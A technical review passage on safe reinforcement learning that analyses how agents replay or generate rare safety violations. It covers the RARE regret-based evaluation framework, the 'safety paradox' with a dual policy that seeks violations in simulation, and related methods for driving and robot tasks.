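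Even if the method picks the right feature, distance limits how much it can increase the violations' share. Saxena and Scheinker show that with β = 0.5, the violations' share grows by at most a factor of about 1 + z²/2, however rare they are. A batch of 256 would contain at most about 0.7 violations at z = 5 and 2.6 at z = 10, compared with 26 when a tenth of the batch is reserved for them.

Some situations are rare only because of how their features combine. In a second experiment, a simulated arm with three joints had to push a disk to a goal. The path was clear in 950 recorded episodes, and in 35 others the arm had to push the disk around an obstacle. The task in those 35 was rare only because of where the disk and goal were relative to each other and the obstacle, since neither position was unusual by itself.

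Scoring single transitions mostly picked out extreme arm positions, which occurred in both kinds of episode. Success on the rare task was between 38% and 51%, compared with 49% for uniform sampling. Saxena and Scheinker then scored 24-step stretches, using the goal's position and the disk's direction and distance from it. Sampling half of each batch from the most unusual tenth of these stretches raised the rare task's share of the data from 6.9% to 22% and its success rate to 69%. Sampling with labels achieved 74%.

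The improvement depended on someone choosing to describe each stretch relative to the goal. Designers no longer have to name the rare event, but they may still have to choose features that make it look unusual. For example, a near miss in traffic can involve a speed and a distance that are each ordinary but dangerous together.

Both experiments used fixed recordings, so they did not test whether the method would preserve rare experience in a buffer that keeps deleting old data. Neither task measured violations. Unusual transitions may be harmless, so a sampler that selects transitions by their distance from the average may fill much of each batch with ones that pose no danger.

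## Using safety tests to decide what is replayed

Testing the policy during training can reveal failures that nobody thought to define an event table for. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) builds such tests into a framework called RARE. It pauses training at intervals, measures how often the current policy succeeds from a selection of states, and uses the results to direct the next round of training. Unlike priorities based on a safety critic's errors, these results don't change just because the agent has learned to predict its crashes.

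### Measuring the failure rate from one state

RARE uses deep statistical model checking. The simulator places the agent in a state, runs the policy until the episode ends, and records whether the agent reached its goal. It repeats the run many times, and the share of failed runs is the estimated failure rate. The runs are separate from training, so the agent takes no random exploratory actions and the policy doesn't change between runs.

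Two numbers describe the quality of the estimate: the largest acceptable error ε, and the chance κ that the true error is larger. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, in *PyDSMC*, a paper on a software tool for such tests, give a formula for the number of runs k, based on Hoeffding's inequality:

k ≥ (b − a)² × ln(2/κ) / (2ε²)

Here a and b are the lowest and highest possible results of a run, which are 0 for failure and 1 for success. RARE's tests during training allow an error of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, so ε = κ = 0.05 and k = 3.69 / 0.005, or 738 runs. The final results allow an error of 1 point, which takes 18,445 runs.

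Hoeffding's inequality holds for any failure rate, which makes it cautious. The usual normal approximation needs fewer runs, especially when failures are rare:

| Allowed error, 95% confidence | Hoeffding | Normal approximation, failure rate 50% | Normal approximation, failure rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 738 | 385 | 16 |
| 1 point | 18,445 | 9,604 | 381 |
| 0.1 points | 1.84 million | 960,000 | 38,000 |

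Sixteen runs are too few to reliably detect a 1% failure rate, since there is an 85% chance that none of them fails. An error of 5 percentage points is too large for rare failures. Another weakness of the normal approximation is that if 1,000 runs contain no failure, its confidence interval has zero width, as if the failure rate were known to be exactly zero. For the same runs, the Clopper–Pearson method, which Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues include among the methods with a real guarantee, gives an upper limit of 0.37%.

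The RARE paper specifies the error and confidence but not the number of runs. With 738 runs per state, if the true failure rate were 1%, the estimate would usually be within 0.7 percentage points of it.

### Why RARE ranks states by regret

A high failure rate doesn't always mean that more training would help. Suppose an agent driving a car on a slippery track reaches the goal from a narrow alley 40% of the time, and the best driver would manage 45%. From a fast approach to a bend, the agent succeeds 50% of the time, but a good driver would manage 90%. The agent fails more often from the alley, but training could raise its success rate there by at most 5 percentage points, compared with at least 40 at the bend.

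Regret measures this room for improvement. With E(s) for the current policy's success rate from state s, and E*(s) for that of the best possible policy, it is

R(s) = E*(s) − E(s)

E*(s) is unknown, so RARE replaces it with the best success rate from earlier tests in or near s, or with 1 if there are none. The tests can measure return instead of success rate, rescaled to the range from 0 to 1.

This substitute can hide a danger that is hard but possible to avoid. Suppose the agent fails every run in the first test of a state. The regret is then 1, and the next round of training strongly emphasizes the state. If the agent still fails every run in the second test, and has done no better from nearby states, the best earlier result is 0. The regret is then also 0, so the state loses its emphasis after one unsuccessful round of training.

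Nearby states can also be misleading. RARE measures closeness by the distance between the numbers that describe two states, such as position and speed. A car may be unable to brake in time from one state but just able to from one cell further back. A good result from the second state would wrongly suggest that training could improve results from the first.

### One training cycle in each variant

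RARE has two variants. RAREID uses the test results to choose starting states, and RAREPR uses them to set replay priorities. Both restart some episodes in states that the agent visited earlier, which is called state restoration. A simulator can usually load such a state directly. Otherwise a separate policy has to steer the agent there first.

In the main experiments, a cycle lasts 10,000 episodes:

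1. The agent picks a starting state, either an original one or one from an archive of visited states.
2. It plays an episode from there and stores the transitions in the replay buffer.
3. It adds states to the archive if their estimated value doesn't fit that of the next state, or if they are unfamiliar. To judge familiarity, it trains one network to imitate another with fixed random parameters. Large errors mark states it has seldom seen.
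4. Every four steps, it trains on a batch of 512 transitions.
5. At the end of the cycle, it reduces the archive to a fixed size, keeping states that differ from one another, and tests the policy from each archived and original starting state.
6. It computes the regrets and updates the starting probabilities (RAREID) or replay priorities (RAREPR).

Each state's weight is its regret plus 0.2, multiplied by ψ for archived states and by 1 − ψ for original starting states. ψ is the average success rate from the original starting states, kept between 0.2 and 0.8, so training shifts towards the archive as the agent gets better at its actual task. The added 0.2 limits the preference for high-regret states, since an archived state with a regret of 1 has only six times the weight of one with no regret.

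The next table shows one cycle for four invented states. The success rate from the only original start is 70%, so ψ = 0.7. Each weight is divided by the total because the starting probabilities in the published RAREID formula don't add up to 1. The last column assumes that all episodes are equally long and that the buffer contains only episodes started in the proportions shown for RAREPR.

| State | Success now | Best earlier success | Regret | New episodes, RAREID | New episodes, RAREPR | Replay draws, RAREPR |
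|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original start | 70% | 80% | 0.10 | 11% | 50% | 27% |
| Narrow alley | 40% | 45% | 0.05 | 21% | 17% | 17% |
| Fast approach to the bend | 50% | 90% | 0.40 | 51% | 17% | 42% |
| Open road | 95% | 95% | 0 | 17% | 17% | 14% |

RAREID starts half of its new episodes at the bend and samples the buffer uniformly, so the bend's share of the training data rises only gradually because earlier episodes remain in the buffer. RAREPR starts half of its episodes at an original start and the other half at an archived state chosen without using regret. It then sets each transition's priority to the weight of its episode's starting state, which immediately changes how often the agent replays old experience.

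In the paper's pseudocode, RAREPR episodes start only from the original states. However, its text describes restarts from the archive, as does the 2024 workshop version by Gros and colleagues. The priority formula also has a separate case for episodes that began at archived states, which would never arise if all episodes started from the original states.

RAREPR gives a crash the same priority as the routine steps before it, so it doesn't replay the moment of failure more often than those steps. But neither variant selects transitions by outcome, so crashes and safe passes at the bend are replayed in their true proportion, as under Keijzer's rule.

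### Earlier evaluation stages

RARE extends two methods from *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Groß and colleagues, 2023): evaluation-based initial distribution (EID) and evaluation-based prioritised replay (EPR). Both divide the possible starting states into regions and test the policy from one state in each. EID then starts more episodes in regions with poor results, while EPR replays more episodes from those regions. Neither uses regret, so both keep emphasising regions where even a perfect policy would often fail.

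The earlier methods also need starting states that cover the whole environment. In their driving task, the car could begin in any free cell of the map. RARE removes this requirement with its archive, so it can work with a single starting line.

In *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, testing reduced the variance in return across starting cells by up to about 40% and slightly raised the average return. These figures come from the best of several training runs, so they are weak evidence of how reliably the methods work. The tests could also use a different objective from the reward. A very large crash penalty made the car drive in circles, but testing how often it reached the goal could direct training towards regions where it did poorly, without changing the penalty.

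### Results on Racetrack and MiniGrid

Gros and colleagues tested agents on three maps of Racetrack, in which a car must reach a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step, the agent can change the car's speed by at most one unit in each direction, and the change fails 25% or 50% of the time, depending on the map. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal and −20 for crashing. They also tested agents in a MiniGrid world, where the agent has to open a door and avoid randomly moving obstacles.

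The baselines were DQN, DQN with prioritised replay, and Go-Explore. Go-Explore also restarts from an archive, but it chooses the states it has visited least often. For one Racetrack map, the paper reports these rates:

| Method | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 50% | 50% |
| Go-Explore | 65% | 35% |
| RARE | 74% | 26% |

RARE had about half as many failures as DQN. In the full comparison, both RARE variants did better than all baselines on the two harder maps and about as well as most of them on the easiest. In MiniGrid, neither version of DQN found the goal. Go-Explore found it, but less often than either RARE variant.

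A failure in these figures isn't always a violation, because an agent also fails if it runs out of time. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues tested an agent on another MiniGrid task with moving obstacles. It reached the goal in 49% of runs but had a collision rate of 0.0, and it often stood still until the time limit. The RARE paper doesn't report crashes separately, so the improvement from 50% to 74% could include both fewer crashes and fewer timeouts.

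The averages also leave out training runs in which the agent never reached the goal. If half of a method's runs failed this way and the other half produced agents with an 80% success rate, its reported average would be 80% instead of 40%. The final tests used the original starting states and the same maps as training, so they did not measure robustness to new conditions.

*Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, a bachelor's thesis (Scherer, 2025), provides minor evidence from simulated robots with continuous movements. On a task called Circle, RARE often improved the average survival rate or episode length, or made results less variable. Results on a second task were preliminary, and the benefit depended on the robot, the reward and the baseline's performance.

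### Restarting near weak states or replaying old episodes

Both approaches raise a weak state's share of the training data, but only restarting adds new experience. Suppose the buffer contains 30 episodes that began at the bend, and a dangerous skid occurs in 1% of such episodes. There is a 74% chance that none of the 30 contains a skid, in which case replaying them more often cannot add one. With 500 new episodes from the same state, the chance that none contains a skid falls below 1%.

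Restarting also shows the current policy's mistakes, whereas old episodes may contain mostly mistakes that the agent no longer makes. But it causes more crashes during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road. Gros and colleagues call this approach "risk-confronting exploration", in contrast to methods that keep the agent away from danger while it learns. Replay can work with recorded data, so it needs neither a simulator nor further crashes.

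The RARE experiments don't provide a clean comparison of the two, because RAREPR changes the starting states as well:

| Method | Starting states | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Original | Uniform |
| RAREID | Original and archived, chosen by regret | Uniform |
| RAREPR | Half original, half archived, regardless of regret | By regret of the starting state |
| Missing comparison | Same as RAREPR | Uniform |

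Without the version in the last row, nobody can tell how much RAREPR's priorities contributed. RAREPR's advantage over DQN might come entirely from the restarts. This is especially plausible in MiniGrid, where DQN never reached the goal, so its buffer had no successful episodes to replay. Restarts from states further along the route make a first success more likely.

The earlier pair of methods allows a better comparison because EID changed only the starting states and EPR changed only the replay priorities. EPR did slightly better in the group's first Racetrack tests, but the car could already start anywhere on the map, so the buffer contained experience from every region. Replay helps less when the buffer has no experience from a dangerous region.

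To test the use of regret in a separate experiment, Gros and colleagues changed a Racetrack map by adding an alley from which even the best policy would often fail. The replay variant trained too much on the alley without regret, and adding regret shifted some of that training to the rest of the map. Regret also clearly raised the starting-state variant's return and goal-reaching rate. These results support ranking states by possible improvement, but they don't show whether the ranking is more useful for restarting or for replay.

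The experiments also do not test whether either approach preserves old failures. The buffer had room for 100 million transitions, and 100,000 Racetrack episodes of at most 100 steps produce no more than 10 million, so no transition was ever evicted. In a smaller buffer, RAREPR could replay an old failure only until it was overwritten, whereas RAREID could return to the archived state and reproduce the failure.

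### What the tests cost

On Racetrack, the first 10,000 episodes of training were followed by nine rounds of 10,000, with a test for each round. MiniGrid had 40,000 episodes and three such rounds. At 738 runs per state, testing the archived states alone would require:

| Task | Archived states | Test runs in total | Test runs per training episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 127 | 840,000 | 8 |
| Maze | 151 | 1.0 million | 10 |
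| Hansen-bigger | 292 | 1.9 million | 19 |
| MiniGrid | 17 | 38,000 | 0.9 |

When the tests measure the return on Racetrack, Hoeffding's formula requires 1,660 runs per state, because returns range from −20 to 100 and the allowed error is 4. The normal approximation would need at most about half as many.

On the Maze map, RAREPR starts an average of 33 episodes per cycle from each archived state. Testing a state with 738 runs therefore takes about 22 times as many episodes as collecting new training data from it for one cycle.

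DQN and its prioritised version trained for the same number of episodes as RARE, but without the extra simulation that RARE used for testing. RARE doesn't store its test runs in the replay buffer, so the comparison is fair in the amount of training data but not in the total number of simulated episodes. To match RARE's total on Maze, DQN would have to train for about 1.1 million episodes instead of 100,000, and no experiment shows how well it would then perform.

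The difference in computing time is probably smaller, because each training step involves updates on 128 transitions on average, while a test step only requires the network to choose an action. In a fast simulator, a million test runs could take less computing than 100,000 training episodes. With a slow simulator or a real robot, the number of runs would matter more, but testing fewer states or testing less often would reduce it.

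## When too few failures are left to replay

Replaying old failures, or restarting from states where the policy tends to fail, works only if there are failures to learn from. An agent produces fewer of them as it gets safer. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, argue that this shortage eventually makes the agent less safe again. To fix this, they train a second policy that violates the safety constraint on purpose.

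### The safety paradox

A safer policy causes fewer violations, so the safety critic trains on fewer of them and estimates danger less accurately. The agent uses the critic to choose its actions, so its policy then becomes less safe. Yang and colleagues call this the safety paradox. They contrast it with sparse-reward problems, where an agent that starts to succeed collects more rewards to learn from.

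The cycle limits itself because a less safe policy causes more violations, which improve the critic again. The violation rate should therefore fluctuate or settle above zero. Both patterns appeared in earlier examples. The DQN that Lipton and colleagues trained on Cart-Pole settled at a constant failure rate, and the Gran Turismo agent with uniform sampling alternated between staying on the track and cutting corners.

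*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) makes the related point that the amount of data needed often grows sharply as the events of interest become rarer. For example, estimating a failure rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 observed failures, which means 10,000 trials if the policy fails once in 100, but 100 million if it fails once in a million.

### What the two theorems prove

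The safety critic in this work estimates

F(x) = E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps from state x to the first violation. F is 1 if x itself is a violation and 0 if no violation ever follows. With γ = 0.97, the value used in the experiments, a certain violation in 10 steps gives 0.74 and one in 50 steps gives 0.22.

Suppose we estimate F by running the policy K times from x and averaging γ^N. Write μ for the mean of N and σ² for its variance. The first theorem limits the average relative error:

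average of |estimate − F| / F ≤ |ln γ| σ/√K + (ln γ)² σ²/γ^μ

The limit rises if violations take longer to happen or if their timing varies more.

The second theorem connects this variance to safety. Here, a policy is safer in a given state if its next step is less likely to bring the agent closer to a violation. The theorem compares two policies in states that are far from a violation but can still lead to one. Both policies must approach the violation with a probability of at least 0.5. The theorem also assumes, among other technical conditions, that no single step can change the distance to a violation by more than a fixed amount. Under these conditions, the variance of the time to violation is at least as large for the safer policy, so Yang and colleagues conclude that a safer policy has a higher limit on its critic's error.

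However, a higher upper limit doesn't mean the error itself is larger. The condition on the approach probability also excludes most policies we would call safe, since a car that keeps its distance from a wall doesn't usually move towards it more often than away. Yang and colleagues need the condition because the first theorem requires a finite average time to violation. A policy with a finite average is certain to fail eventually, so the theorems only compare policies that fail sooner with policies that fail later.

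The proof of the second theorem also has a gap. It makes the policy safer in one state at a time and assumes that the variance for all other states stays the same. This is wrong if the agent can reach the changed state from another state.

### A random walk that starts ten steps from a violation

Yang and colleagues illustrate the argument with a random walk. At each step the agent moves one unit towards a violation with probability p and one unit away with probability 1 − p. Let m be the average number of steps it takes to get one unit closer. With probability p this takes a single step. Otherwise the agent has used a step and fallen back by one unit, so it must now make up two units:

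m = p + (1 − p)(1 + 2m), which gives m = 1/(2p − 1)

A similar calculation gives a variance of 4p(1 − p)/(2p − 1)³ for each unit. If the violation is L units away, the agent has to gain L units one after another. The times for the separate units are independent, so their means and variances add up:

μ = L/(2p − 1)

σ² = 4p(1 − p)L/(2p − 1)³

For L = 10 and p = 0.9, the time to violation has a mean of 12.5 and a variance of 7. For the safer policy with p = 0.6, the mean is 50 and the variance is 1,200.

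The paper's appendix multiplies the variance by L² instead of L, which would give 70 and 12,000. This is correct only if every unit takes exactly as long as the first. The qualitative conclusion still holds, because the variance rises as p falls towards 0.5 with either formula.

The true error can also be calculated for this walk. The table compares it with the first theorem's limit for L = 10, γ = 0.97 and K = 100 runs, using the standard deviation of the estimate as the true error.

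| Chance of a step towards the violation | Mean steps to violation | F | Theorem's limit on relative error | True relative error | True absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.5 | 0.69 | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 0.30 | 520% | 6% | 0.019 |
| 0.51 | 500 | 0.10 | 480 billion % | 16% | 0.016 |
| 0.4 | Infinite | 0.005 | None | 88% | 0.005 |

The relative error grows as the policy becomes safer, as the paradox predicts, but far more slowly than the limit. As p falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the error grows eightfold, while the limit grows almost 300-fold. The limit's second term doesn't depend on K, so at p = 0.6 the limit would stay above 500% even with a million runs, while the true error would be 0.06%.

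At p = 0.4, which the theorems exclude, only 1.7% of walks reach the violation. The relative error is large, but the absolute error is no larger than for the most dangerous policy. The absolute error matters more here because the agent compares the critic's output with a fixed threshold. Yang and colleagues treat an action as safe if its estimate is at most 0.1, so an error of 0.005 around a true value of 0.005 would not change that decision.

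The theorems also keep K constant, as if the agent collected equally many runs from every state no matter how safe it became. In practice, a safe policy seldom visits states near a violation, so the critic has few examples from there and may forget what it learned from them. The theorems don't cover this problem, so the evidence for the paradox comes mainly from the experiments.

### A second policy that looks for violations

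The proposed algorithm, feasible dual policy iteration, trains two policies. The main policy maximises the return among actions that the critic rates as safe, and reduces the estimated danger where the critic rates an action as unsafe. The dual policy has its own critic and is trained to reach a violation as soon as possible.

The dual policy activates when the running average of the share of steps that the main critic rates as safe exceeds a threshold d, set to 95%. It then collects half of the new steps. The total number of steps is the same as for other algorithms, so the main policy collects less data. In plotted paths from two navigation tasks, the main policy steers around the hazards and the dual policy goes through them.

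A limit δ on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence keeps the two policies close. This divergence is the average log ratio of the probabilities the two policies give to an action. Yang and colleagues limit it to 5 in both directions.

The main critic has to estimate how dangerous the main policy is, so it can't treat the dual policy's data as if the main policy had produced them. Each state that the dual policy reaches therefore gets an importance weight, which is the product, over the steps of that episode so far, of

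(main policy's probability of the action) / (dual policy's probability of the action)

The product stops at the state in question because later actions can't affect whether the agent reached it.

Suppose a crash requires three wrong turns in a row. The main policy takes each wrong turn with probability 1% and the dual policy with probability 50%, so the main policy crashes once in a million attempts and the dual policy once in eight. Each of the dual policy's crashes gets a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008. Since one in eight attempts crashes, the average weight per attempt is one in a million, which is the main policy's true risk. With 800 attempts, the dual policy would crash about 100 times and the estimate would typically be within 9% of the true risk. Estimating the risk that accurately from the main policy's own crashes would take over 100 million attempts.

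Like full importance weights in replay, the correction gives violations no extra weight in the critic's objective. The benefit is that the critic trains on many different violations with small weights, whereas the main policy alone might never produce one.

The weights become unreliable over long episodes. If the divergence is at the limit of 5, the logarithm of each factor averages −5, and a typical weight after ten steps is e^(−50). Almost all violations would have no effect on training, while a few episodes would have enormous weights. Even the policies in the example, with a divergence of only 1.6, would produce a typical weight of about one in ten million after ten turns. Yang and colleagues find that limiting the divergence keeps the weights from vanishing, but they don't report how large the weights were. The algorithm also stores each state's weight when it collects the step, although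 both policies keep changing afterwards.

### Violations and returns on 14 tasks

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 14 simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with five random seeds each. In eight tasks, a point-shaped robot or a car had to, for example, reach a goal or push an object without breaking the safety constraints. In the other six, robots had to move without exceeding a speed limit. The cost is the average number of steps per episode that violated a constraint.

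The most informative comparison is with the same algorithm without the dual policy, where violations made up less than 1% of the buffer in nearly all tasks during the last tenth of training. With the dual policy, their share was about ten times as high in most tasks. Even 1% is 50 times the share in the earlier example of 200 violations in a million transitions, so failures may have been much less scarce in these tasks.

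The buffer could hold two million transitions, the full length of training, so it never deleted a failure. The version without the dual policy still had sudden rises in cost at the end of training. This suggests that keeping every old failure is not enough if the agent samples them uniformly.

Averaged over the 14 tasks, the full method had the lowest cost of all nine algorithms, and its return was almost the same as that of the version without the dual policy, which had the highest. The paper gives exact figures for six tasks, one of which, SafetyHopper, doesn't appear in its list of 14. The figures are averages over the last tenth of training, with standard deviations across seeds:

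| Task | Cost without dual policy | Cost with dual policy | Return without | Return with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.61 ± 0.24 | 0.09 ± 0.06 | 26.5 ± 0.4 | 25.8 ± 0.5 |
| PointPush | 0.78 ± 0.52 | 0.44 ± 0.67 | 19.1 ± 6.6 | 22.7 ± 1.2 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 2,809 ± 23 | 2,832 ± 9 |
| Walker2dVelocity | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 2,787 ± 126 | 2,620 ± 148 |
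| HumanoidVelocity | 0.09 ± 0.08 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 5,351 ± 184 | 5,270 ± 202 |
| SafetyHopper | 2.23 ± 3.15 | 0.33 ± 0.39 | 2,948 ± 228 | 3,119 ± 76 |

Only PointGoal shows a clear reduction in cost, of nearly five standard errors, with a slightly lower return. The reduction is about two standard errors on HumanoidVelocity and less than one on PointPush. A different algorithm that simply penalises violations had an even lower cost on PointPush, 0.38 ± 0.27. HalfCheetahVelocity had no room for improvement. Returns overlap on most tasks.

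Yang and colleagues also measured the critics' errors on 100,000 states in four tasks. The errors clustered near zero with the dual policy and were more spread out without it, which supports the claim that more violations make the critic more accurate. But it's unclear from the paper whether both critics were tested on the same states. If each was tested on its own policy's states, the safer policy's critic had an easier task, because the correct answer was close to zero more often.

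### When the dual policy makes things worse

Yang and colleagues varied the threshold d and the divergence limit δ on eight tasks. A lower d activates the dual policy more readily, and a higher δ lets it drift further from the main policy. The table gives costs as a percentage of the costs of PPO, which ignores safety. The column without CarPush is calculated from the published per-task results.

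| Setting | Average cost | Average cost without CarPush |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.98 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| d = 0.95, δ = 5 (standard) | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| d = 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| d = 0.50 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| δ = 2 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| δ = 10 | 6.0% | 1.4% |

Lowering d from 0.98 to 0.90 reduced the average cost, as expected if the critic benefits from more violations. Lowering it to 0.50 raised the cost to several times the standard level. Yang and colleagues suggest that the training data then differed too much from what the main policy encounters. But the whole increase came from CarPush, and the other seven tasks had about the same average cost as with the standard setting.

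Raising δ to 10 did more damage. Costs rose on most tasks, with the largest increase again on CarPush, where the return fell to 2% of PPO's. This fits the problem with the weights, since a larger divergence makes them more extreme. With δ = 2, costs were slightly lower than with the standard setting, but so were returns.

### The missing comparison with replay

Yang and colleagues argue that methods such as prioritised replay can't break the cycle, because reweighting stored data has a limited effect when violations are inherently rare. They did not test this, as none of their baselines uses prioritised replay or reserves a share of each batch for violations.

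The argument is convincing when the buffer contains almost no failures, or only failures that the current policy would no longer cause. It is weaker for these experiments. If 0.5% of two million stored steps were violations, the agent would have 10,000 violations to replay, enough to fill a tenth of every batch with much less repetition than in the example with 200. The Gran Turismo event table results also suggest that careful storage and replay can at least weaken the cycle.

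A direct test would be to train the version without the dual policy on a fixed share of violations per batch and compare its costs with those of the full method. If the costs were similar, the benefit would come from training on violations more often. If the full method still had lower costs, the benefit would more likely come from new failures close to the current policy's behaviour.

### Changing the environment instead of the policy

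A simulator can also produce failures by making dangerous conditions more common. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) adjusts how often the simulator produces conditions that nobody can control in reality, such as the wind around a helicopter. It alternates between making these adjustments and improving the policy. It has no replay buffer and learns from each new episode. Importance weights correct for the changed frequencies, so the policy still learns to maximise its expected return under the real frequencies.

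The method chooses the frequencies that minimize noise in the policy's gradient estimate, so nobody has to specify beforehand which conditions matter. In a modified Mountain Car task, 1% of episodes had a shifted landscape and penalties 1,000 times as large. The method learned to produce such episodes about 80% of the time when the agent had separate features for normal and rare episodes, and about 90% when the agent could not tell them apart.

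A rough calculation gives a similar number. Noise is lowest if the simulator draws each type of episode in proportion to its real frequency times the typical size of its gradient. If gradients grow with the penalties, that product is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for rare episodes and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for normal ones, so rare episodes should make up 10/10.99, or 91%, of the simulated episodes. At 80%, each rare episode has a weight of 0.01/0.8 = 0.0125 and each normal one a weight of 0.99/0.2 = 4.95.

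In this task the simulator chooses the condition once per episode, so the weight is a single ratio that doesn't shrink with every step the way the dual policy's weights do. Over 48 runs, ordinary training made almost no progress on the combined penalty because it improved only on normal episodes. Ciosek and Whiteson's method greatly reduced the penalty, although its agent at first learned more slowly on normal episodes. They also tested a simulated robot arm that was occasionally close to a wall. Their method learned to avoid the wall even when it was close, while the baseline could not solve the task.

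Calculating the weights requires knowing how often each condition really occurs. If designers assume that a dangerous wind occurs in 1% of flights and the true figure is 5%, training will give that wind too little weight. The method also can't produce a hazard that the simulator's adjustable conditions don't include.

### Traffic that provokes crashes

Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated traffic around a test car, rather than the car itself, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, the researchers removed long stretches of normal driving from the training data and kept the dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light. A test car then meets rare events sooner, which makes testing much cheaper.

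*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a closely related method that removes the states between critical ones and links each critical state directly to the next. A state is critical if its estimated value is above zero when crashes are the reward. If only 10 of 1,000 steps in a drive are critical, information about a crash travels back through 10 steps instead of 1,000. The links also guard against the divergence that Panahi and colleagues saw when a buffer kept only isolated steps.

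The filter depends on existing estimates of which states are critical, so the method removes a dangerous state from the training data if its estimated value is wrongly zero. The method also has a different purpose from the dual policy. It trains traffic to expose weaknesses in a finished driving system, and making that system safer requires a further step, such as adding the resulting crashes to its training data.

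### Seeding the buffer with labelled examples

An agent can also start with examples of danger it didn't have to experience. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) placed 1,000 transitions in the buffer before training a simulated car to avoid traps. They labelled each transition safe or unsafe according to whether the car was inside a trap. All the methods they compared failed less often in training with these examples, and their own improved considerably.

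Their method trains the critic to overestimate risk. An extra term in the loss raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the buffer, so untested actions that the policy favours look more dangerous. The agent redraws its action up to 100 times to find one with an acceptable estimated risk. Unlike the dual policy, this method doesn't require the agent to seek out danger, because the critic gives high risk estimates where it lacks data.

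Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that without such examples, an agent that learns about danger only from its own failures has to fail a few times. Seeding reduces the number of failures, but labelling examples takes work, and the test covered only one environment. The effect may also fade in a long training run. If half of the 1,000 transitions were unsafe, they would make up only 0.05% of a buffer of a million, and a first-in-first-out buffer would delete them first. A separate buffer would preserve them, but they could not show new ways a changed policy might fail.

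### Why deliberate violations belong in a simulator

If violations make up a tenth of a two-million-step buffer, the agent has committed 200,000 of them. Yang and colleagues designed their method for training in a simulator, where violations cause no real damage and only the final policy has to be safe. An agent that learns in the real world has to be safe throughout training. For that case, they point to methods that allow violations only inside a model of the environment and improve that model with newly collected real data.

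The dual policy's violations are only as realistic as the simulator. If simulated tyres lose their grip too easily, the dual policy will find skids that would never happen on a real road, and the main policy may become too cautious. If the simulator has no black ice, the dual policy can't find the skids that black ice would cause. Yang and colleagues tested each agent in the environment where it had trained, so their results don't show whether the policies would stay safe where the simulator is wrong.
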